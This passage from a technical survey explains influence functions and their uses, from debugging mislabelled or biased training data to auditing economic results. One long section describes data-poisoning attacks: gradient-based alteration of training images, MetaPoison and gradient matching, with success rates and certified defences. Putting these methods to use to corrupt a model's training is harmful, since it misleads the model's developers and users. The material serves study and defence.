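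Koh and Liang also explained why influence estimates can still be useful when training stops early. If the gradient of the risk is not zero, a Newton step after giving one example more weight has two parts. One comes from the remaining gradient and is approximately the same whichever example gains weight. The other is proportional to the influence estimate, so the estimates can still rank the examples correctly.

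The correlation of 0.86 is encouraging, but it comes from a tiny network and covers only the examples with the largest influence estimates. Retraining from the trained weights is also an easier test than retraining from scratch, although *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found similar correlations with both. That paper reported much less reliable estimates for deeper networks. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, suspect that the validation procedures cause some of the apparent fragility.

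### Dogs, fish and hospital patients

Koh and Liang used influence to compare two classifiers trained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. One was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. The other was Inception v3, a large pretrained image network in which they retrained only the top layer. This is equivalent to logistic regression on the network's features, so the risk is convex.

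Both models correctly classified the same picture of a fish. In the support vector machine, a training image's influence fell to almost zero as its pixel distance from the test image grew. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs were mostly harmful. Distance mattered much less in the Inception model, whose two most helpful images shared the distinctive features of clownfish. Some of its most helpful training images were dogs that the model represented very differently from the test fish.

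In their second case, Koh and Liang planted a fault in the training data of a logistic regression model that used 127 features to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The roughly 20,000 training patients included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had been, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set.

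The coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. Koh and Liang picked one misclassified child and computed the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not been readmitted improved the prediction, and the other three made it worse. The formula for changing a feature then showed that the child indicator contributed much of this influence. An analyst who thought to break down the errors by age would also have found the problem, but the influence estimates required only one wrong prediction to start from.

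### Finding label errors

The same estimates can help people check labels. An example's self-influence is its influence on its own loss. With the sign reversed, so that larger values mean more influence, it equals ∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a survey and benchmark, explains that a low value suggests other examples have similar features and labels, which makes the label more trustworthy. In logistic regression, self-influence is the squared residual times xᵀH⁻¹x. It therefore depends on both how unusual the inputs are and how badly the model fits the label, much as Cook's distance combines leverage with a residual.

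Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, flipped 10% of the labels, and fitted a logistic regression. They then simulated a person who inspects the emails in order of self-influence and corrects any flipped labels. Across 40 repeats with different flips, inspecting by self-influence repaired the dataset faster than inspecting in order of loss, highest first, or at random.

Later studies with flipped labels suggest that influence functions work reasonably well but have no special advantage:

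- *f-INE* (2025) mislabelled 20% of the MNIST digits. Its own method recovered 3.83% more of them on average than influence functions did, and did about as well as TracIn, which multiplies gradients at checkpoints saved during training and needs no Hessian.
- *Integrated Influence* (2025) flipped 10% of the labels in samples of 1,000 images and found that all the methods it compared had similar accuracy.
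- *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) proposes methods that outperformed Koh and Liang's sampled series at every noise level.
- *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) scored training images by their influence on misclassified test images instead. Flipped labels tended to be harmful both in MNIST and in a set of chest X-rays.

Real labeling errors are harder to find than random ones. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, tested self-influence on Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They shuffled 10% of the labels, and 94% of the shuffled examples were among the 30% with the highest self-influence, but only 29% were in the top 20%, which is not much better than chance. Among 205 examples that experts had reviewed, none of those with wrong labels was in the top 20%. When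 annotators make the same mistake repeatedly, other examples support it, which may be why its self-influence is low.

Self-influence scores were fairly stable when Bejan and colleagues changed the starting parameters, the order of the data and the batch size. The rank correlation between the original and new scores was between 0.73 and 0.93, depending on the task and the layers used. An earlier study had found correlations below 0.07 for influence on other examples. Self-influence scores were less stable when the model's architecture changed.

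Deleting the examples with the highest self-influence helped mainly when the training data were very noisy or the test data came from another source. For a translation model trained on web text, keeping only the 10% of examples with the lowest self-influence raised BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 21.4 to 30.5. On Natural Questions itself, deleting the 10% with the highest self-influence lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 59.1% to 58.5%.

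### Bias in word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) asked which documents make an embedding associate science with men and the arts with women. They measured this association with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each science or arts word, the test calculates how much closer the word is to male words than to female words. It then subtracts the average for arts words from the average for science words, and divides the result by the standard deviation across all the science and arts words.

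They studied GloVe, which fits vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. Removing a document changes the counts, so they used Koh and Liang's formula for replacing training examples. Even the sampled series was too slow for a whole corpus, so they held all the parameters fixed except each word's main vector. The Hessian then splits into a separate block for each word, only 200 by 200 in their larger experiment. Because the WEAT depends on a short list of words, they had to update only those words' vectors for each document before recomputing the bias.

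Retraining with a different random seed changes the measured bias by more than removing a typical document does, so Brunet and colleagues checked their estimates by removing sets of documents and retraining. Across two corpora and two versions of the test, the squared correlation between the predicted and actual bias was at least 0.985. The estimates were too small when a removal reversed the bias, but they still ranked the sets correctly. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) treats this as strong evidence that the approximation can replace retraining.

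In Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents with the largest estimated contributions reduced the bias by 40%, compared with 4% for ten documents chosen by a simpler method based on word counts. In twenty years of *New York Times* articles, removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the bias. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe (less than 1% of the corpus) also lowered the bias in word2vec, a different embedding method, from 1.35 to 0.11.

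Most of the top articles made sense. Reports on male scientists increased the bias, and an article on the obstacles facing women in astronomy decreased it. But many of the top articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". Both "astronomy" and "hers" were among the rarest words in the test. The influence estimates therefore also revealed a weakness in the WEAT score. A few documents can easily move a rare word's vector, so anyone could manipulate the score by choosing documents that contain the test's rare words.

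*Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extended the approach to deep networks whose training objective is unrelated to the bias test.

### Auditing a prediction

Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, used influence to estimate how much a prediction would change if the model had been trained on different data. One way to find out is to refit the model to many bootstrap samples, as bagging does. Instead of refitting, they approximate each new parameter vector as

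θ̂ − (nH)⁻¹ Σ (wᵢ − 1)gᵢ,

where wᵢ is the number of times example i appears in the bootstrap sample and gᵢ is the gradient of its loss. They run the model with each set of parameters, and the standard deviation of the predictions is the uncertainty score. In large samples, its square is approximately Jaeckel's variance formula applied to a single prediction. The score is high if the model fits similar training examples badly, or if the prediction depends on directions in which the training data barely constrain the parameters. Two examples count as similar if the model's outputs for them respond to the parameters in similar ways.

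They tested the score on eight regression datasets, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. On most datasets, the score detected large errors better than three alternatives that also work on an already trained model. On data from a power plant, none of the methods did much better than chance.

Schulam and Saria also turned the scores into probability distributions for the outcomes and compared them with deep ensembles, which combine several trained networks. The ensembles had better likelihoods on all eight datasets, narrowly for house prices and by a large margin for yacht resistance. The comparison may understate what Schulam and Saria's method can do, because they took the ensemble results from an earlier paper and had not tuned their own network for each dataset. An ensemble still seems preferable when there is enough compute to train several networks, and the influence-based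 score when only one finished model is available.

### Language classifiers

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied the method to BERT, a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned its last four layers on two tasks, deciding whether a film review is positive and deciding whether one sentence entails another, with 10,000 examples for each. With the sampled series, computing the influence of all 10,000 examples on one prediction took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor.

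To check the estimates, they removed a tenth of the training data at a time, retrained, and measured the average change in the model's confidence in its original predictions:

| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, reviews | Change in confidence, entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the prediction | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Most opposed to it | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| Least influential | −1.30% | +1.01% |
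| Random | −1.67% | +0.13% |

The estimates clearly identify supportive examples as a group. Removing opposing examples has a much smaller effect, and the experiment does not test whether individual examples are ranked correctly.

Han and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in the entailment model. The model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". But the most influential training examples, both supporting and opposing, were unrelated pairs of sentences that shared many words. This suggests that the model relied on shared words instead of the grammar of the passive voice.

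To measure this, they fitted a quadratic curve relating each training example's influence to the share of words its two sentences had in common. A large positive coefficient means word overlap is high at both extremes of influence. For test pairs designed to have complete overlap, the coefficient was about 0.0033, whether or not the model predicted entailment. For ordinary pairs it was 0.00065. When they added "not" to the second sentence of designed pairs in which the first sentence entailed the second, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They caution that a pattern among the influential examples does not prove that the model used it.

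They also compared influence with saliency maps, which highlight the input words to which a prediction is most sensitive. The two methods were broadly consistent for film reviews but not for entailment, where the answer depends on how words relate to each other.

### Why a few outliers top every list

Influence often gives users disappointing explanations, because the same strange training examples keep appearing. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a logistic regression on MNIST and found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Only 2,704 different training images appeared, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.168.

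An outlier can have more influence on a prediction than a typical example that is much more specific to that prediction. This happens because influence depends on the length of the vector H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), which describes how far reweighting the example z moves the parameters. Apart from the sign, influence is this length times the length of the test gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose the test gradient has length 1. An outlier with a vector of length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 has an influence of 2, while a typical example with a vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 has an influence of 0.9.

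Barshan and colleagues instead asked which example can change the test loss most if reweighting may move the parameters by only a fixed small distance δ. The largest permitted change in weight is δ/‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)‖, so the answer is the example with the largest influence after dividing by ‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)‖. This leaves only the cosine. A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses and divides by the square root of self-influence. The two versions gave similar results. The table compares the first version with ordinary influence; the last three rows come from removing the top example for each of 100 test images and retraining:

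| Property of the most helpful training image | Influence | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct images across 10,000 test images | 2,704 | 8,582 |
| Average probability of its correct label | 0.168 | 0.929 |
| Average change in test loss on removal | 0.0106 | 0.0084 |
| Average distance the parameters move | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| Average overall change in training losses | 0.879 | 0.080 |

The examples chosen by relative influence have about 80% as much effect on the test loss as those chosen by ordinary influence, but only a tenth as much on the rest of the model. In a network that guesses the language of a surname, the top examples for the Russian name Vasyukov were Russian names misclassified as Japanese, such as Jugai, under ordinary influence, and names ending in "kov" under relative influence. Barshan and colleagues note that someone debugging a model may still want to see the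 outliers, and they did not test whether users find the new explanations more helpful.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, checked how often the training example that a method ranks highest belongs to the class that the model predicted. Averaged over their experiments, the rate was 37% for influence, 78% for relative influence and 99.6% for the cosine between the plain gradients. They recommend the cosine for showing users similar examples.

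This test checks whether an explanation looks plausible, so a correct influence estimate can fail it. For example, the dog images that helped Inception recognise a fish would fail. The test also favours the gradient cosine, because in logistic regression the cosine includes a factor that is never negative for two examples with the same label. But Hanawa and colleagues found that influence failed mainly because a few training examples, whose gradients were very large after scaling by the Hessian, ranked highest for test images of many different classes. Barshan and colleagues had identified this problem earlier.

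## Data poisoning attacks since 2012

The changed-input formula estimates how a small change to a training example would affect a test loss. Attackers can use it to cause mistakes in a model, as well as developers to find out why mistakes happened. In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds to data that someone else will use to train a model. Some attackers want to raise the model's overall error rate. Others want to change its prediction for one chosen input without affecting the rest of its behaviour, so that nobody notices.

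Developers who train models on data from the web or users can rarely check all of it. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which 28 organisations feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

### The attacker's problem and its gradient

Suppose the attacker controls the input x of one training example, z = (x, y), and wants to raise some function A of the fitted parameters, such as the average loss on a set of test examples. The problem is to

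maximise A(θ̂(x)) over x, where θ̂(x) minimises R(θ, x).

This is a bilevel problem, because the attacker's objective depends on the solution of a second optimisation problem, the training of the model. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that all earlier attacks of this kind on two-class models fit the same form.

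To climb towards a higher A, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to x. There is usually no formula for θ̂(x), but the gradient of the risk is zero at θ̂(x) whatever x is. Differentiating that condition with respect to x gives

H dθ̂/dx + ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)/n = 0,

and solving for dθ̂/dx and applying the chain rule gives

dA/dx = −∇A(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z, θ̂)/n.

If A is the loss on one test example, this is exactly the changed-input influence formula. Koh and Liang acknowledge that security researchers had already derived the same result from the optimality conditions, though those researchers did not mention influence.

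The formula gives only local information, so an attacker who follows it can miss the most damaging change, even when training is a convex problem. In the earlier example, a line through the origin fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 5) has a loss of 1.47 on the test point (4, 4). The derivative of that loss with respect to the third point's x is −1.75, so an attacker would lower x from 3. If the attacker takes small steps and refits the line after each one, x ends at 1.45, where the loss reaches a local peak of 4.20. Moving the point to x = −3.45 would have raised the loss to 23.8, but small uphill steps can't reach it because the loss falls to zero at x = 0.

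### Support vector machines and other convex models

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, added one point to the training data of a support vector machine and used the gradient to choose its position. Because the hinge loss has no derivative at its corner, they differentiated the optimality conditions that Cauwenberghs and Poggio had used to delete examples exactly. As long as no example changes group (ignored, on the margin or beyond it), the solution varies smoothly with the added point, and solving a linear system gives its rate of change.

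Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with only 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they show, adding a single image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%, though the results varied a good deal with the choice of training images. The added image had a wrong label and looked odd (for example, a 7 whose lower part had straightened towards a 1). They also assumed that the attacker knew all the training data, an assumption they call generally unrealistic but useful for finding the worst case.

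With a linear kernel, the error could grow without limit as the added point moved away from the data, so the point's position had to be restricted. This is a known weakness of methods that do not bound the influence of extreme predictor values.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the approach to any model with a convex and sufficiently regular training problem, provided that the attacker's changes are continuous. They replace the training problem with its optimality conditions and apply the implicit function theorem, as in the derivation above. Their attacker minimises the trained model's distance from a desired model plus a measure of the effort needed to change the training data.

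In one experiment, they altered data on 1,600 wines so that a support vector machine would predict quality from alcohol content alone. This took an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method. In another, they made a logistic regression spam filter ignore the word "credit" with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for the simpler method. They had claimed that the attack on the support vector machine was a convex problem, but later told Steinhardt, Koh and Liang that this was wrong. The three recorded the correction in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017).

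Their third example needs no iteration, because least-squares coefficients are linear in the responses. Records of the number of days each year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000, have a slope of −0.1 days per year. The attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the counts. The best way to do so depends on how the attacker measures effort:

| Effort to minimise | Changes that flatten the trend | Total change |
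|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | Every year except 1950, by up to 5 days at either end | About 255 days |
| Sum of absolute changes | One year at the end of the record, by about 170 days | About 170 days |

In the first row, each year's change is proportional to the slope's sensitivity to that year's count. In the second, the whole change falls on a single year with the highest sensitivity. Changes of a few days per year would look like ordinary weather, but 170 extra frozen days in one year would be absurd. The day counts follow from Mei and Zhu's formulas and the rounded slope.

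### One altered photograph

Koh and Liang applied the attack to image networks in 2017, using the classifier of dogs and fish described earlier. It was trained on 1,800 images and correctly classified 591 of 600 test images. For each of the 591, they looked for changes to the training images that would flip the prediction. The changes were too small to alter an image's standard 8-bit representation, so nobody could see them.

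| Training images altered | Share of the 591 predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | All but one |

They attacked each test image separately, with its own altered training set. In another test, they altered one training image to raise the average loss on 30 pictures of Koh's dog, and this flipped 16 of the 30 predictions.

These results are striking, but Koh and Liang again trained only the top layer of the network. This made training a convex problem, for which the influence formula is well founded. The fixed layers below also magnified the attack, turning a small change in pixels into a large change in the features that the top layer learned from. An altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by roughly the whole of that distance when measured in features.

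Koh and Liang found that the attack pushed the image's features in directions where the training data varied little, so few other images counteracted the change. Ambiguous images made good targets because the model fitted them badly, and one of the most useful contained both a dog and a fish. Koh and Liang expected attacks to become harder as the training set grew, and suggested that a defender could detect altered images by examining their features.

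### Why full networks are harder

If the victim trains every layer, the network usually meets neither of the formula's requirements, which are an invertible Hessian and accurate training to a stationary point. Conjugate gradients avoid storing the Hessian but still assume that training has finished. The features also change during training. The attacker doesn't know the random starting parameters or the order of the examples, so an image altered to suit one trained network may have no effect on the next.

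Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the stationary point by differentiating through the training steps. Gradient descent updates the parameters by θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇R(θₜ, x), where η is the step size. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

dθₜ₊₁/dx = (I − ηHₜ) dθₜ/dx − η∇ₓ∇L(z, θₜ)/n,

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. The derivative starts at zero and builds up as training proceeds. If the Hessian and the last term were constant, it would converge to −H⁻¹∇ₓ∇L/n, the implicit formula, through the same series that Koh and Liang used to approximate H⁻¹. Stopping early therefore loses accuracy mainly in flat directions, but it gives the right derivative for a model that also stopped early. To save memory, they run the training steps in reverse and recompute the earlier parameters instead of storing them.

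The method worked on small models. An attacker who controlled 15% of the training data could raise the error of linear spam filters to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden units to 25%. Ten poisoned digits among about 1,000 did not significantly raise the error of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, although the same number raised the error of a logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues tentatively concluded that deep networks may be more resilient, at least when less than 1% of the data is poisoned.

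### Short look-aheads and gradient matching

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) showed in *MetaPoison* that this resilience has limits. They differentiated through only two training steps at a time but averaged the result over 24 networks at different stages of training, regularly restarting some from new random parameters. Two steps give a crude derivative for any one network, but Huang and colleagues argue that a more exact derivative would overfit to that network, while the attacker needs changes that work on networks not yet trained.

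They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. If the victim fine-tuned a network that the attacker already had, altering about 25 images succeeded every time. If the victim trained a network from scratch, altering 500 images succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the network and the classes. An older method, which makes the features of altered images match those of the target, never succeeded in their tests when the victim trained from scratch, because it relies on the features staying nearly fixed during training.

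Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, dropped the look-ahead. Let g_adv be the gradient of the loss on the target image with the attacker's label. An attacker who could put the mislabelled target in the training set would add g_adv to the victim's updates directly. Geiping and colleagues instead altered other, correctly labelled images until the sum of their gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as g_adv, measured by cosine similarity.

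A first-order expansion shows why this can work. If the victim takes a gradient descent step of size α using a training gradient g, the attacker's loss changes by about −α gᵀg_adv. If the cosine between g and g_adv is positive, a small enough step lowers both the training loss and the attacker's loss. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the cosine stays above a fixed positive number from some point in training onwards, and the steps are small enough, the victim's parameters approach a stationary point of the attacker's loss.

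The product gᵀg_adv is the influence formula without H⁻¹, applied to one training step, so there is no Hessian to invert and the parameters don't have to be at a minimum. But the attacker aligns the gradients at only one set of trained parameters, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the alignment will carry over to a new network. It did carry over in the network examined, where the average cosine stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data but became negative during training on clean data.

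When 1% of CIFAR-10 was altered, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against an 18-layer network trained from scratch, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. It also succeeded 80% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, with 0.05% of the images altered. Computing those changes took less than four hours on one graphics processor, while Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

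### What training from scratch does to success rates

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that published attacks used different networks, dataset sizes and limits on changes to the images, and that small variations in setup affected the results. An attack that matched the target's features succeeded 92% of the time in a setup close to the original. Its success rate fell to 51% when the victim used a standard optimiser and randomly cropped and flipped the training images, and to 7% when the target was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for.

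They then tested several attacks on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions, altering 1% of the training images and changing no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The table gives the success rates. The three polytope and collision methods all work by placing the altered images' features at or around those of the target.

| Attack | Top layer only, network known | Top layer only, network unknown | All layers, from scratch |
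|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The first column is closest to Koh and Liang's experiment, since the victim trains only a linear layer on fixed features that the attacker knows. When the attacker doesn't know the features, the best result falls from 85% to 8.5%, and training from scratch reduces it further. Gradient matching does much better from scratch, but its 26% is far below the 90% in the original paper. The benchmark allows half the pixel change that paper did and averages over three kinds of network, only one of which the attacker has.

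Older attacks sometimes survive full training. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the bullseye method succeeded 44% of the time from scratch and gradient matching 32%, but with only 25 trials of each, the difference could easily be chance. The percentage of altered images isn't a reliable guide to the danger. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, success rates followed no consistent trend.

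### Certified bounds

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Steinhardt and colleagues instead bounded the damage that any attack could do against one kind of defence. In their setup, the attacker adds εn points to n clean ones. The defender discards points outside a fixed permitted region, such as those too far from the centre of their class, and fits a model to the rest by minimising a convex loss.

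The argument starts from the fact that losses are never negative, so the fitted model's loss on the clean data is at most its loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The fitted model minimises that total, so no other model can have a lower one. For any parameters θ, the clean loss after an attack is therefore at most

(average clean loss at θ) + ε × (largest loss at θ of any permitted point).

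Suppose some θ has an average clean loss of 0.04, and no permitted point has a loss above 0.2 at θ. Adding 30% poisoned data can then raise the clean loss to at most 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10, whichever permitted points the attacker chooses. The defender finds the θ that minimizes this bound by solving a convex problem, and the same calculation produces an attack that nearly reaches the bound. To turn this into a bound on test error, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the training and test losses are close and that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data.

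With 30% poisoned data, they certified that a support vector machine's error would stay below 7% on handwritten 1s and 7s and below 10% on the dogs and fish. The worst error in any attack they ran was 4%. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute this to the roughly 90,000 word features, most of them irrelevant. These figures are for a defender who knows the true class centres. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the error on the digits reached 40%.

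The dog and fish images used here also appear in Koh and Liang's attack. The two results look opposite but are compatible, because the certificate limits the average error over all test images, and flipping one chosen prediction barely changes that average. The certificate also requires a convex loss. In a deep network, an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, and the bound would no longer hold.

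### Voting, noise and influence-based detection

Voting can protect individual predictions from poisoning, even when the models are neural networks. In deep partition aggregation, the defender divides the training data into parts, trains one model on each, and takes the most common prediction. An altered example affects only the model trained on its part, as long as the alteration does not move it to another part. If 60 of 100 models classify an image as a fish and 40 as a dog, nine such alterations cannot change the outcome. The drawback is that each model learns from only a hundredth of the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by combining smaller parts into overlapping training sets.

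Another defense is differentially private training, which restricts each example's effect on the model and adds noise to the gradients. This resembles bounding influence in a robust estimator. It works against gradient matching, but Geiping and colleagues had to give up more than 20% in validation accuracy to bring the attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, also lists bagging, regularisation and strong data augmentation as defences. Ordinary augmentation, in the form of random crops and flips, cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5% in one test, but the rate rose back to 91% when the attack accounted for them. Huang and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of ensuring that no single source supplies a large share of the data or of any one class.

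Influence estimates can help the defender too. Koh and Liang suggest measuring a model's vulnerability by the size of the changed-input influence. After a suspicious prediction, a developer could also rank the training examples by their influence on it, as Koh and Liang did for the misclassified child in the hospital data.

This is less promising against attacks like gradient matching. The altered images have correct labels, and a network that fits them closely gives them small gradients, so ordinary influence may rank them low. There may also be hundreds of them, each with a small effect, so a developer tracing the error back to its cause would need to estimate the effect of removing the whole group.

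## Removing many points, or fitting many parameters, in convex models

An analyst can estimate the effect of removing a group of points by adding up their influence estimates. The sum can be badly wrong even in linear regression, which satisfies every convexity assumption. In the earlier masking example, with two identical bad points at x = 10, the summed estimates give a rise in slope of 0.026 when both are deleted, but the actual rise is 0.625.

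One cause is that the influence formula leaves the removed points' curvature in place, although a group can supply much of the total. If c identical points each have leverage h, they supply a share ch of the curvature in their direction, and the exact change from removing them is the sum of their individual influence estimates divided by 1 − ch. In this example c is 2 and h is 0.479, so 1 − ch is 0.042 and the exact change is 24 times the sum.

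The other cause is a large number of parameters, which raises the average leverage and so makes influence less accurate even for single deletions. In a linear regression with 1,000 examples and 10 parameters, the leverages average 0.01, and the influence estimate is about 1% too small for a typical deletion. With 500 parameters they average 0.5, and the estimate is only about half of the actual change. A penalty lowers the leverages, but they can still be high when a classifier has more features than examples, as many do.

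### Groups of up to a quarter of the data

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether the sums are still useful. They fitted logistic regressions with a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖² to five datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission of diabetic patients | 20,000 | 127 |
| Spam emails | 4,137 | 3,289 |
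| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| Handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 |
| Texts about chemicals and diseases | 24,177 | 328 |

For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group. Removing random examples tends to change a model little, so they built most of the groups from examples with something in common, such as similar features or a strong influence on the same test example.

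The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted effects were usually too small, often by a wide margin. The exception was groups whose removal lowered the test loss. For these groups, a linear approximation to a convex loss overstates the decrease.

Koh and colleagues found that a Newton step, which removes the group's curvature as well as its gradient, came close to the retrained result in most cases, so they studied the gap between the Newton step and influence. For copies of a single example, the Newton estimate of the change in a test prediction is again the influence estimate divided by 1 − ch. The Newton estimate is therefore larger by a factor of at least 1 and at most 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the summed Hessian without the penalty. Influence thus underestimates the Newton effect, and a strong penalty limits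 the underestimate.

This guarantee does not extend to mixed groups. On artificial data, Koh and colleagues constructed groups for which influence and the Newton step had opposite signs. Even for copies, the factor can differ so much between groups that the ranking fails. Their penalties were too weak for the theory to explain the high correlations, and they left the explanation as an open question.

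The estimates also worked for groups that the researchers had not constructed. Automatic rules labelled the chemical and disease texts, and ranking these rules by influence gave the same order as ranking them by their actual effect on the overall test loss. Rules that labelled more examples had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. In a set of 392,702 sentence pairs, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of individual crowdworkers' contributions was 0.77 to 0.86.

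### Dropping a small share of an economic dataset

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asked whether removing less than 1% of a dataset could reverse a published conclusion. Their method computes each observation's influence on the result, sorts the observations, and removes those whose influence most opposes the desired change. Refitting the model once then gives the exact effect of removing them. If the conclusion changes, it depends on those observations, even if the influence approximation was poor.

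Their example is a randomised trial of small loans in Mexico, with about 16,500 households. Access to loans appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 per fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of $5.88. The influence estimate for one household predicted that removing it would raise the estimated effect by $4.95. Refitting without that household (0.006% of the sample) gave an estimated gain of $0.40. Refitting without 15 households (0.09%) gave a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

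The change of sign is not very surprising, because the original estimate was within one standard error of zero. A similar change is more surprising in a study of public health insurance in Oregon. The estimated effect of insurance was a 9.9 percentage point increase (standard error 1.8) in the share of people whose reported health was not poor. Removing 155 people, 0.66% of the sample, made the estimate slightly negative.

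An estimate with a small standard error can still be sensitive to removing data, because standard errors shrink as the sample grows, while the effect of removing a fixed share of the data does not. If the influence values follow a normal distribution, removing the most influential 1% of points can move an estimate by about 0.0266√n standard errors. That is 3.4 standard errors for 16,500 observations and 27 for a million. This can happen even when the model is correct and there are no outliers.

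The test is very demanding because it removes the worst possible 1% of observations, chosen with knowledge of the outcomes, and a new population would rarely differ from the sample in exactly that way. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating results that fail as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them.

### Searching for the worst group

Failing to find observations whose removal would overturn a result doesn't show that the result is robust. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) pointed out in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* that selecting the observations with the highest influence scores can miss the decisive ones, even in simple regressions.

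Four points are enough to show this. A line through the origin fitted to (1, 3), (1, −3) and two copies of (2, 2.5) has a slope of 1. Suppose we want to lower the slope as much as possible by removing two points:

| Points removed | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of exact single deletions | Actual fall in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| One copy of (2, 2.5) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
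| (1, 3) and one copy of (2, 2.5) | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Both copies of (2, 2.5) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Both kinds of score select (1, 3) and one copy of (2, 2.5), which lowers the slope to 0.4. Removing both copies of (2, 2.5) instead would lower it to 0. Removing one point at a time and refitting after each removal doesn't help, because this stepwise method removes (1, 3) first and cannot put it back.

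Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that such failures can occur in linear regression even when the effect of each single deletion is calculated exactly. In this example, removing all c copies of a point has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, a factor of 6 here, which they call amplification. The opposite problem is cancellation, where removing a second point partly undoes the effect of removing the first. They found that the stepwise method captures many, but not all, of these interactions.

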